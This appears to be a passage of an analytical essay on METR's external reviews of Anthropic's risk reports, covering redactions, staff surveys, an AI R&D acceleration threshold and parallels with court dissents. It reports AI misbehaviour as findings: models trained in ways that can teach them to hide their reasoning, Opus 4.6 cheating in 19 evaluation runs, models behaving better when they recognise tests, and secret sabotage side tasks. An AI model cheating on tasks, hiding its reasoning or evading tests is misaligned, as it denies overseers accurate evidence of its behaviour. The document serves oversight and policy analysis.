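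METR's questions also uncovered an error. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, as it had done with OpenAI for GPT-5. One concerned whether training had rewarded or penalised what the model wrote in its reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its real reasons. Anthropic first answered that this training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers. It also got permission to interview employees who had not seen those answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account did not differ substantially from the company's.

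Alongside METR's review, Anthropic released an internal one from its Alignment Stress-Testing team, by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger. METR, an outside body, had seen a draft of the internal review both before and after redaction, so it knew what Anthropic intended to remove, although its published comments on redactions concern the main report. Anthropic went further than its current policy requires by publishing an internal review under its reviewers' names.

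### Four tests for a redaction

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the passages it planned to remove from the pilot report. METR applied four tests and used them again for the next report, on Claude Opus 4.6.

For the first test, scope, METR looks at how much the company removed and what kind of material it was. For justification, METR considers whether it agrees with the reasons the company gave in public. For balance, it weighs the company's legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency. For materiality, it considers whether any removed passage matters to a point on which METR and the company disagree.

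| Test | Pilot report | Claude Opus 4.6 report |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Small passages on data filtering, training methods, differences between models and internal research | Five passages, each marked with a footnote |
| Justification | Agreed that the material could aid misuse or was commercially sensitive | Mostly agreed, but suggested a better label for one passage and found another label partly wrong |
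| Balance | Reasonable | Reasonable, though Anthropic could have released some of one passage at little cost |
| Materiality | Two removed details mattered to METR's assessment | No large influence on METR's conclusions |

The partly wrong label described a passage as intellectual property. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) explains that the passage was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Only someone who had read the hidden text could have made this small correction.

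Materiality is the most useful of the four tests for judging a dissent, because readers need to know when the passage supporting a reviewer's objection is missing. In the pilot, the material details supported METR's agreement. One was an estimate of how much more "effective compute" had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. Effective compute measures how much computing power it would take to reach the same performance if training methods had not improved. The other detail concerned how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold both but recommended that it summarise them. The final report gave some details of the difference between the models and disclosed that METR had received the estimate, so readers could see that METR's agreement depended partly on a number they didn't have.

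The four tests cover only text that the developer wrote into a report and then removed. They miss evidence that the developer left out from the start, so a report can pass all four while most of its evidence stays private. For Opus 4.6, METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included material that it had shared with METR only in correspondence. The February 2026 risk report had no redactions for METR to comment on, yet the section METR reviewed relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not see.

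### Claude Opus 4.6: a mild concurrence

In March 2026, METR again agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about sabotage risk, this time that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. But METR had two major objections to Anthropic's argument for that conclusion.

One concern was that Anthropic's tests for dangerous goals might not be sensitive enough. The tests put a model in artificial situations, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. METR also knew of fairly mild misbehaviour that the tests had missed, so they could have missed something worse. While measuring time horizons, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not looked for cheating in exactly the same way in both models.

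METR's other objection was that Anthropic's main evidence for the upper limit of the model's abilities was a survey of 16 employees, which METR did not trust to catch worrying new capabilities. METR wanted Anthropic to predict what kinds of long task the model would fail at, so that someone could test those predictions.

As a result, METR marked itself "uncertain" about one of the four claims supporting Anthropic's argument, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests. METR's confidence in the overall conclusion also rested partly on the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

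This review is best classed as a mild concurrence, because METR accepted the conclusion but found important parts of the argument weak. Someone who read only that "METR agreed with Anthropic" could not distinguish this review from the pilot, where Anthropic's own evidence had been enough.

Anthropic did not have the evidence from weeks of public use when it decided to release Opus 4.6 in February, so readers cannot tell from METR's agreement in March whether that decision was sound. Public use is also better evidence about some dangers than others. If a model could easily automate whole research projects, users would probably notice within weeks, but a model that was good at hiding sabotage could appear harmless over the same period.

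### The survey of 16 employees

METR's next review, published in May 2026, focused on the same survey. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of the company's autonomy tests, so these could no longer rule much out, and Anthropic relied primarily on what its staff thought.

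The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)." An employee who thought the chance was 45% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 1%, so even a unanimous result would have been weak evidence that the risk was very low.

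METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists other faults in the staff survey. Staff read at the start that the survey would be a main input in ruling a higher risk level in or out, and a heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see." METR thought this wording could nudge people towards lower estimates. Its own trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity also led METR to doubt that people are good at judging such effects on their work.

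Of the 16 employees, three at first thought a replacement within three months was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and afterwards reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. The company said the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

METR objected that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, and that an employee might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. METR had no reason to think the pressure was strong in this case, but had seen only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic could have partly avoided this problem by also following up with some employees who had given reassuring answers.

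Anthropic then told METR that one of the five had not directly answered the question a second time, explaining that this person "was clearly answering something different." But METR wrote in the summary of its original review (METR, 2026) that Anthropic had wrongly counted a missing response as a negative one. It would have been more accurate to say that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer.

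The employee whose answer was missing may not have been a dissenter, since they might have agreed with Anthropic if asked the right question. But the company reported agreement that it did not have. Readers of the Opus 4.6 system card could learn that five people had initially given other answers, but not that one of the five had never reversed theirs. This is also the closest the series comes to evidence about candour, though any pressure would have come from an employer's private messages rather than from publication.

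METR also objected to Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. It replied that progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while humans chose the overall direction. It recommended that Anthropic track earlier signs of acceleration, such as improvements in the efficiency of its algorithms.

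Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any important field. The May review is therefore the clearest concurrence in the series, though it was nearly a dissent. METR wrote that it would "likely disagree" with the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. In practice, METR would first have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have rated some issues critical if the answers were not good enough. A reviewer with the same opinions but an earlier deadline might therefore have had to dissent.

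### Original and updated reviews

Developers can respond to a review by changing the report. A draft of METR's review of the pilot listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed three significant and nine minor ones. METR disclosed these totals in a footnote, but readers cannot see most of the objections that Anthropic addressed.

METR published an original and an updated review for the two reports on Opus 4.6. It sent Anthropic a draft of its sabotage review on February 25, 2026, and received a revised report on March 3. In the updated review, METR dropped two significant issues, six minor ones and one already settled in private correspondence, and it listed all nine in an appendix. For example, Anthropic had argued that dangerous goals would mainly come from reinforcement learning, and METR had replied that they could plausibly arise in other stages of training.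 After the revision, METR withdrew that objection and moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that training was unlikely to produce such goals.

The pair of reviews published in May differed slightly from the other pair because METR based the updated version on corrections it expected Anthropic to make, including a clear statement about the missing survey answer. METR promised another update if the actual corrections affected its opinion. For both pairs, METR (2026) advised people to read the original review, because it covered the report as METR had first received it.

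Publishing both stages is fair to the developer, which gets credit for fixing a mistake, and to the public, which can still learn that the mistake was there and that an outsider had to point it out. If METR had published only the updated review in May, a reader could easily have thought that Anthropic had described its survey accurately from the start. But the revisions resolve only METR's objections to the report. Opus 4.6 was already public when METR began its review, so even an objection that Anthropic fixed within a week came too late to affect the release decision.

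When a developer answers a reviewer privately, the public record is less complete. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 refused safety research tasks less often than earlier models, and METR wanted to know why. The company explained in correspondence to METR's satisfaction, and METR dropped the issue, but readers do not know what the explanation was.

Private information sometimes counted against the company. Anthropic told METR that there were faults in its experiments on whether the model could secretly complete suspicious side tasks, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability but slightly more worried that other experiments had undiscovered faults.

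### The August 2026 report and an unused veto

Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14, 2026, covering the period to July 15. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes. It also disclosed an internal model that it did not plan to release. METR reviewed two sections of the report separately, with very different access for each.

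Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their work on *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20, as relatively lightweight. They relied only on the internal version of the report. A reviewer who has only the report can find a gap in its argument but would have trouble finding an error in the facts behind it. METR discovered the mistaken answer about training pressure in 2025 and the missing survey answer in 2026 by asking about things that were not in the reports.

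Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's review but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions. METR had accepted these terms before Anthropic announced new ones for outside evaluators, and it expected later work to follow different rules.

The absence of a known veto is difficult to interpret, because the public might never learn of a review that was blocked. Anthropic's earlier agreements partly solved this problem. The company held a general veto over both reviews of Opus 4.6, but it allowed METR to say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way. If Anthropic had blocked either review, outsiders could have noticed that it never appeared.

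A veto could also influence reviewers before they write anything, and a statement that no conclusions changed during the company's check can't rule this out. The two reviews of Opus 4.6 show little sign of it. METR criticised the central evidence in both, and in the second it reported that Anthropic had misdescribed its own survey. The only redaction in either review reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how training had changed since Opus 4.5. However, METR reached a conclusion that Anthropic shared in both reviews, so they don't show how the company would use a veto over a dissent.

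### The early-warning threshold

METR's November 5 review of the section on automated research came closer to a dissent. This time METR received the private version of the risk report and extensive internal data, as part of a wider study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

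METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low. But METR thought it "plausible" that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold by then.

The disagreement concerns a doubling in the speed of AI progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's definition of dramatic acceleration has two conditions. Overall progress in AI capabilities must be, or be expected to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the increase comes from AI automating the research rather than from, say, faster growth in computing power. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was writing personally and had not worked on its study.

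Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but one of less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Using numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. By Brinsa's account, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

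METR's complaint about the wording seems right. Suppose the uncertainty around 1.97 follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, a figure invented for this example. The chance that the true value is above two would then be about 44%. If Anthropic was right that its estimate was probably too high, and the best guess was really 1.8, the chance would still be about 16%. The public statement put the value on the more likely side of two in both cases, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two or how unsure the company was.

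A calculation from one indicator cannot settle whether Anthropic met its definition. The definition described by Cotra also concerns progress in capabilities, whereas Anthropic's public claim, as reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), concerned its research work. Staff might run experiments twice as fast and still improve their models by less than twice as much, because they wait for computing power or because many of the experiments fail.

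METR agreed with Anthropic about the risk but offered a qualified dissent about the threshold, saying only that Anthropic had plausibly crossed it. Anthropic had written something very similar in private, so METR's disagreement was mostly with the company's public statements. The review gave outsiders a better idea of Anthropic's own uncertainty, which the company could have disclosed in August by adding one sentence.

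The distinction may also affect how much outside scrutiny Anthropic must accept. Its policy requires external review when a model has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the report on that model is heavily redacted. If METR was referring to the same threshold, review stays voluntary if the company judges a model to be just below it. Anthropic gave METR deep access anyway, but the incentive to judge a model below the threshold is a good reason to have an outsider check close calls.

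Anthropic soon changed its public position, writing in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought it had already met it, based on the policy and METR's published study of the acceleration. Neither statement proves that the August report was wrong, because both describe the autumn, while METR's review was about July. But the filing weakens any argument that the threshold's status was too sensitive to discuss, since Anthropic itself raised it with investors.

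### How late the reviews came

METR published all five reviews after Anthropic had put the models into use:

| Report reviewed | Review published | Time after deployment | Anthropic's power over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report on sabotage | October 28, 2025 | About five months for Opus 4, 12 weeks for Opus 4.1 | Check before publication under an NDA |
| Opus 4.6 report on sabotage | March 12, 2026 | About five weeks | Veto and redaction |
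| February 2026 report, automated research | May 2026 | At least three months for Opus 4.6 | Veto and redaction |
| August 2026 report, misalignment | October 20, 2026 | At least 97 days | Veto and redaction |
| August 2026 report, automated research | November 5, 2026 | At least 113 days | Redaction of non-public information |

The delay figures for the August report start from July 15, the last day it covers, so the delay was longer for models Anthropic had deployed earlier. By the time METR published the November review, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, which the August report did not cover.

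Neither METR nor Anthropic is solely responsible for the delay. For the February report, METR began its official review on March 6, sent a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14, and shared both final versions with Anthropic on April 27. Much of that time went to questions and answers that improved the review.

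## The redacted METR report of November 2026

METR's last review of an Anthropic risk report drew on a longer study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR published that study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on the same day as the review, November 5, 2026. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

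Anthropic broadly agrees with the report's conclusions, so there is no sign that the redactions hid a dissent. The redacted report shows how a dissent might look if a developer let a reviewer publish a verdict but kept the supporting evidence private.

### The October terms

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and had begun talks with others, including Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic wanted evaluators to have expertise in testing frontier models and to be independent, which rules out holding equity in the company they evaluate.

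Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

Anthropic's reasons for keeping some safety information private were that some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information." Its solution was to let evaluators see this material and then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. EconoTimes also reported a caution from Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access; outsiders can't repeat an analysis without the data behind it.

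METR had set out its own approach to risk assessment a day earlier, on October 14. In the November report, it cited that approach as the basis for its right to disclose redactions and how they affected its findings. A redaction statement was therefore part of the arrangement and did not depend on Anthropic's goodwill at the end.

METR could also criticise the redactions. But it acknowledged that its willingness to do so might affect its future access to companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

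### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The study ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also showed METR its forecasts for a future model and its analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work. As usual, METR took no payment but had free access to the company's models, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

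Brinsa reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, but that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a gradable result. The main public measurement behind this estimate was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

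| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 | 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| Anthropic's index, other reasonable methods | varies | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis including all developers' models | 1.4 | |

A multiple of 1.9 means Anthropic made roughly two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. The confidence interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks produced the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

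METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, which would make its recent improvement look larger than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress has doubled, then on the simplest reading the other 20% alone would have raised the pace to about 1.2 times the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the increase came from AI. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code and now tried far more ideas.

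In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Someone who prepares an experiment in an hour may still have to wait a week for the computers to run it.

### Disagreement within METR's team

By Brinsa's account, most but not all of the METR team accepted the estimate of about two. Readers cannot tell from the word "most" how large the minority was, or whether its members thought the true figure was higher or lower.

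METR partly made up for this by listing reasons it could be wrong in either direction. The acceleration might be greater if full automation was closer than it seemed, or smaller if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 had been unusually slow or other causes had contributed more than METR thought. The best models were also scoring increasingly close to the top of Anthropic's benchmarks, which made further improvement hard to see. A reader can guess from this list what a sceptical team member might have argued, but can't tell whether anyone on the team did.

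That is probably enough for a disagreement between, say, 1.7 and 2.3, but it would be too little if someone who had seen all the private data doubted that there was any lasting acceleration. The difference matters more than usual here because, as METR wrote, much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations." When the public can't see the evidence, a different reading by someone who has seen it is one of the few checks available.

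METR was more specific about a possible conflict of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

### What Anthropic removed

METR's report includes a table showing which important evidence METR could discuss and which it could not. Bot Mutiny lists the private items as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Algorithmic progress is improvement from better methods, without more computing power. A bottleneck is anything that could hold back further acceleration, such as a shortage of chips for experiments.

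According to METR, Anthropic explained the redactions by saying that the confidential details could help its competitors go faster. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them for the same reason. METR did not endorse this reason, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal."

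The redactions seem to have weakened the report's forecast more than its measurement of the current pace. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one of METR's central conclusions was that it had observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, and that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Readers can therefore use the published index to argue about whether the pace has doubled, but they have much less evidence about whether it will double again.

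Anthropic let METR publish enough about its unreleased models to change what an outsider could reasonably conclude about its rate of progress. Mowshowitz notes that the scores for these models raise the estimated multiple from about 1.7 in an earlier system card to 1.9, and make it hard to argue that the rate had not changed apart from a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model. Someone who looked only at released models could still make that argument.

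METR's redaction statement was also fuller than some of its earlier ones. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with several companies, deciding whether a removed passage was relevant enough to mention was "a subjective judgment call." Companies had some interesting details removed that supported METR's key claims, and METR did not always note the removal. METR attributed parts of the pilot's design, including an option for companies to withdraw silently, to its need for good relationships with them. In November, METR described every redaction that was important to its conclusions, either in the table or at the relevant point in the text. It admitted that some were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

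Anthropic also limited the study in a way that involved no redaction. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Readers know about the gap only because METR disclosed it.

### How the redaction right fits the October terms

In October, Anthropic kept the power to require that certain sensitive findings be redacted. In November, METR reported that Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information," which covers almost everything in a study of internal data.

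Much of the difference is probably due to timing. Anthropic announced its new terms nine weeks into an eleven-week study, and METR did its October 20 review of another section of the risk report under terms agreed earlier. Anthropic may also have held a broad legal right but used it more narrowly. Its stated reason for the November redactions is close to one of the two reasons it gave in October for keeping information private.

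Narrower terms might not have saved much of the evidence, however, because a study of how fast Anthropic improves its models is mostly about computing power and training methods. A rule that allows redaction only of commercially sensitive information about those topics would be very broad for such a study. The same rule would be narrow for a report on Anthropic's biological safeguards, which an evaluator could write in detail without mentioning either topic.

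With a defined list of permitted redactions, an evaluator could still object that a passage fell outside the list, as METR did with the partly wrong label in its review of the Claude Opus 4.6 report. If the developer can redact anything non-public, the evaluator can argue only that a redaction is unwise.

### Requests from the House of Commons

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic on November 27. He asked for the full report by December 4 or an explanation of each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

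On the day of the deadline, Anthropic refused to provide the unredacted report or the omitted material. In a letter to Byrne, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White gave this one reason for all the redactions without addressing them individually. White conceded that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

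Byrne replied the same day with a smaller request. Byrne (2026) recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by Friday, December 11. Anthropic had not publicly answered this second request by December 5.

Byrne's distinction is a good one. Members of Parliament do not train frontier models, so a confidential copy would speed up a rival only if someone leaked it or the committee published too much. White mentions neither risk in the letter. Anthropic could reasonably worry that other legislatures would then ask for copies, and that each copy would make a leak more likely, but it has not made that argument in the correspondence. Anthropic had already shown the evidence to METR, an outside body with no public office.

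The committee would also need people who could interpret what it received, since METR's own specialists did not entirely agree. The UK AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic, would be an obvious place to find them.

Mowshowitz had proposed something similar in the United States. He thought Congress should see the complete report, and he endorsed the writer Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. He would have preferred fewer redactions in the public version but accepted them if the report could not have been released otherwise.

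### Cotra's case for publishing evidence

Six weeks before METR's report came out, Ajeya Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. She was again writing personally and not for METR. She considers the science weak and says companies do not yet make claims about loss of control precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute. At this stage, she thinks evaluators do more good by producing evidence than by verifying statements. Readers would still have to trust that evaluators were not lying, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions.

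One of Cotra's three arguments is that companies need to learn from each other before they can agree on safety standards. Competitors find it socially and legally difficult to exchange detailed information in private, so they mostly learn from each other's public papers, system cards and risk reports. These are rarely detailed enough for another company to copy a safety method and test whether it works on its own models.

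She also wants scientists outside the industry to be able to take part. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but gain much less than company employees from moving fast, so they might strike a different balance between safety and speed. They now know too little about what happens inside the companies to contribute much.

Finally, she argues that if an evaluator publishes only an overall verdict, outsiders can't easily tell a careful investigation from a lenient one. Publishing the evidence and methods lets other scientists judge the work, and makes it harder for a company to benefit from choosing a lenient evaluator.

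Anthropic's reason for the redactions conflicts most directly with Cotra's argument about learning. Cotra wants competitors to read these reports and copy what works, and Anthropic redacted material to prevent such copying. Both can be right about different material, since copying a method for monitoring AI agents would make a rival safer, but copying a more efficient training method would mainly speed up its AI development. Judging by METR's descriptions, the November redactions mostly covered the second kind, so Cotra's argument gives little reason to publish the redacted material.

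Her argument about outside scientists is stronger. Economists and computer scientists could say a good deal about whether a shortage of chips will slow AI research if they had the analysis of bottlenecks. They might not need every figure, and a selected group could read the analysis in confidence.

The case for checking the evaluators seems the strongest of the three here. METR's main forecast depends on evidence that readers can't see, its team was divided, and it has an interest in staying on good terms with the companies that give it access. None of this suggests that METR got the answer wrong, and its disclosures count in its favour. But a reader who suspects METR of being too alarmed, or too accommodating, has no good way to find out. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some intellectual property. She notes that METR published its methodology, but not its prompts or code,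 for its August investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. The November redactions went much further because they removed the evidence itself.

### Commercial secrets and information hazards

A secret that speeds up AI development can be an information hazard even if nobody misuses it. In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. If he is right, publishing a shortcut that let several competitors move faster would increase the danger to everyone.

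The same secret matters a great deal to Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei described a six-week delay as "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A detail that saved a rival six weeks would shrink Anthropic's lead by about as much as a six-week delay would.

So publishing the secret can harm both Anthropic and the public, but the danger to the public comes later and less directly. Suppose a rival is twelve weeks behind Anthropic and a published detail halves the gap. Anthropic immediately loses half its lead. The public has not yet lost anything, because the most capable model in the world is no more capable than before. But a second company will soon have a model at that level, and Anthropic may feel less able to stop and fix a problem with a competitor so close behind.

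That indirect danger matters, and Byrne was too quick to treat Anthropic's reasoning as a sign that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. But Anthropic has not separated the two harms either. In the letter, White mentions commercial sensitivity and the acceleration of other developers in the same sentence, and doesn't say which redactions Anthropic would keep if only public safety counted.

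If revealing a technique is dangerous because it speeds up AI research, Anthropic also adds to the danger by using it. A company that keeps using such a technique while hiding it from others protects its own position at least as much as it protects the public. Anthropic can partly answer this objection by pointing to Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. A legal limit would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals.

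The safety argument is probably stronger for some of the items METR listed than for others. Details of bottlenecks could help a competitor decide which obstacle to remove first. An estimate of algorithmic progress is less useful, because knowing that methods improved threefold in a year (an invented figure) does not reveal what the methods are, although it might persuade a rival to invest more in finding them. A forecast for a future model mainly reveals Anthropic's plans, so the reason for redacting it appears to be mainly commercial.

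Most of this information should also lose its value to competitors fairly quickly. If the leading companies are only months apart, an Anthropic estimate from October 2026 will be of limited use to its competitors a year later, but readers could still use it to check whether METR had judged the evidence well. Publishing the redacted material after a delay would address much of Anthropic's stated concern, though it would come too late for anyone who has to decide now.

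California's SB 53 lists trade secrets and public safety as separate grounds for redaction. Those rules do not cover METR's report, but if Anthropic had labelled each redaction with its grounds, readers could at least have seen how much of the missing evidence it said it withheld for safety and how much to protect trade secrets.

### The delay to Anthropic's next model

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a large amount of text and other data. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on the news. The headline is slightly misleading, since Anthropic paused training rather than a release.

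*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the delay was primarily to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the quality of its alignment. No security incident had prompted the delay. Amodei did not include METR's findings among his reasons, and METR's study had assessed neither weight security nor alignment.

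Amodei's essay came weeks after METR's report, as Ortutay (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but the timing is weak evidence of a connection. In September, when METR was about halfway through its work, Amodei had already given the speed of AI progress as a reason to slow down. White did mention METR's findings and Amodei's essay in the same letter to Byrne. She called the findings "serious" but attributed his call for slower development to the accelerating pace of the whole industry.

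METR's findings may still have influenced the decision. Anthropic's staff had spent eleven weeks answering METR's questions about how fast they were moving, and the company had to read the report to redact it before publication. METR's earlier reviews had all appeared after Anthropic deployed the models they covered. This report came out before Anthropic began pretraining its next model, early enough to affect how the company built it.

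## Court dissents

METR disclosed in November that some of its team did not accept the main estimate, but it did not report what they thought instead. Some courts let dissenting judges publish their own signed opinions, while others do not reveal that any judge disagreed.

### Signed opinions and single judgments

Ginsburg's lecture *The Role of Dissenting Opinions* (2007) places the US Supreme Court between two older traditions. British appeal judges traditionally each gave an opinion, and the public worked out the result by reading them together. Courts in continental Europe issued one judgment, without naming its author or disclosing any disagreement. Since John Marshall's time as Chief Justice (1801 to 1835), the US Supreme Court has usually issued one opinion for the Court, but any justice may also publish a separate one.

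French courts still follow the continental practice of not publishing dissents, as does the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which doesn't publish vote counts either. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is not an EU body, publishes signed dissents.

A 1970 reform allowed judges of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court to publish separate opinions, but judges of the ordinary courts still may not. According to *Judicial Dissent* (2010), legislatures that made this exception generally did so because constitutional courts review the acts of parliaments and governments and therefore have a political function. A company's decision to release a frontier model can affect many people who had no say in it, so this reasoning gives some support to publishing disagreement about the decision.

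### What Ginsburg and Scalia saw in dissents

Ginsburg thought there was "nothing better than an impressive dissent" for improving the majority's opinion. Her 1996 majority opinion required the Virginia Military Institute to admit women, and she said Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent had made it much better than her first draft. Once, a dissent she had written for herself and one colleague persuaded enough other justices to become the opinion of the Court.

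In both cases the dissent had its effect before publication, because the justices read each other's drafts. Justice Louis Brandeis often withheld a dissent if the majority changed its opinion enough, or if he thought the ruling would do little harm, but his colleagues knew he could publish. An AI reviewer whose dissents must stay confidential may still persuade a developer with a good argument, but the developer risks much less by ignoring it.

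A dissent can also influence later courts and legislatures. In the *Dred Scott* case of the 1850s, the Supreme Court held that Black Americans whose ancestors were brought to the country as slaves could never be citizens. Justice Benjamin Curtis wrote in dissent that Black people had been citizens of at least five states when the country was founded. Scalia, whom Ginsburg quoted, thought such dissents "augment rather than diminish the prestige of the Court", because people can later see that some justices recognised a terrible mistake.

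Ginsburg aimed one of her own dissents at Congress. In 2007, the Court ruled that Lilly Ledbetter, a manager at a tire plant, had complained too late about unequal pay. Ginsburg wrote in her dissent that Congress could correct the ruling, and she read a summary aloud in court, which justices rarely do. The House passed a bill about two months later, and Congress enacted a corrective law in 2009. A reviewer's dissent could similarly show a legislature or regulator the gaps in a developer's safety rules.

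Ginsburg thought justices should leave some disagreements unpublished. She agreed with Brandeis that settling a legal rule is usually more important than settling it correctly. This is a good reason not to publish a dissent about an ambiguous tax provision, since taxpayers can plan around a poor rule if they know what it is. It is a weaker reason for a reviewer to stay silent about a model's dangers, because a settled estimate of a risk is of little use if it is wrong.

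### Why judges often do not dissent

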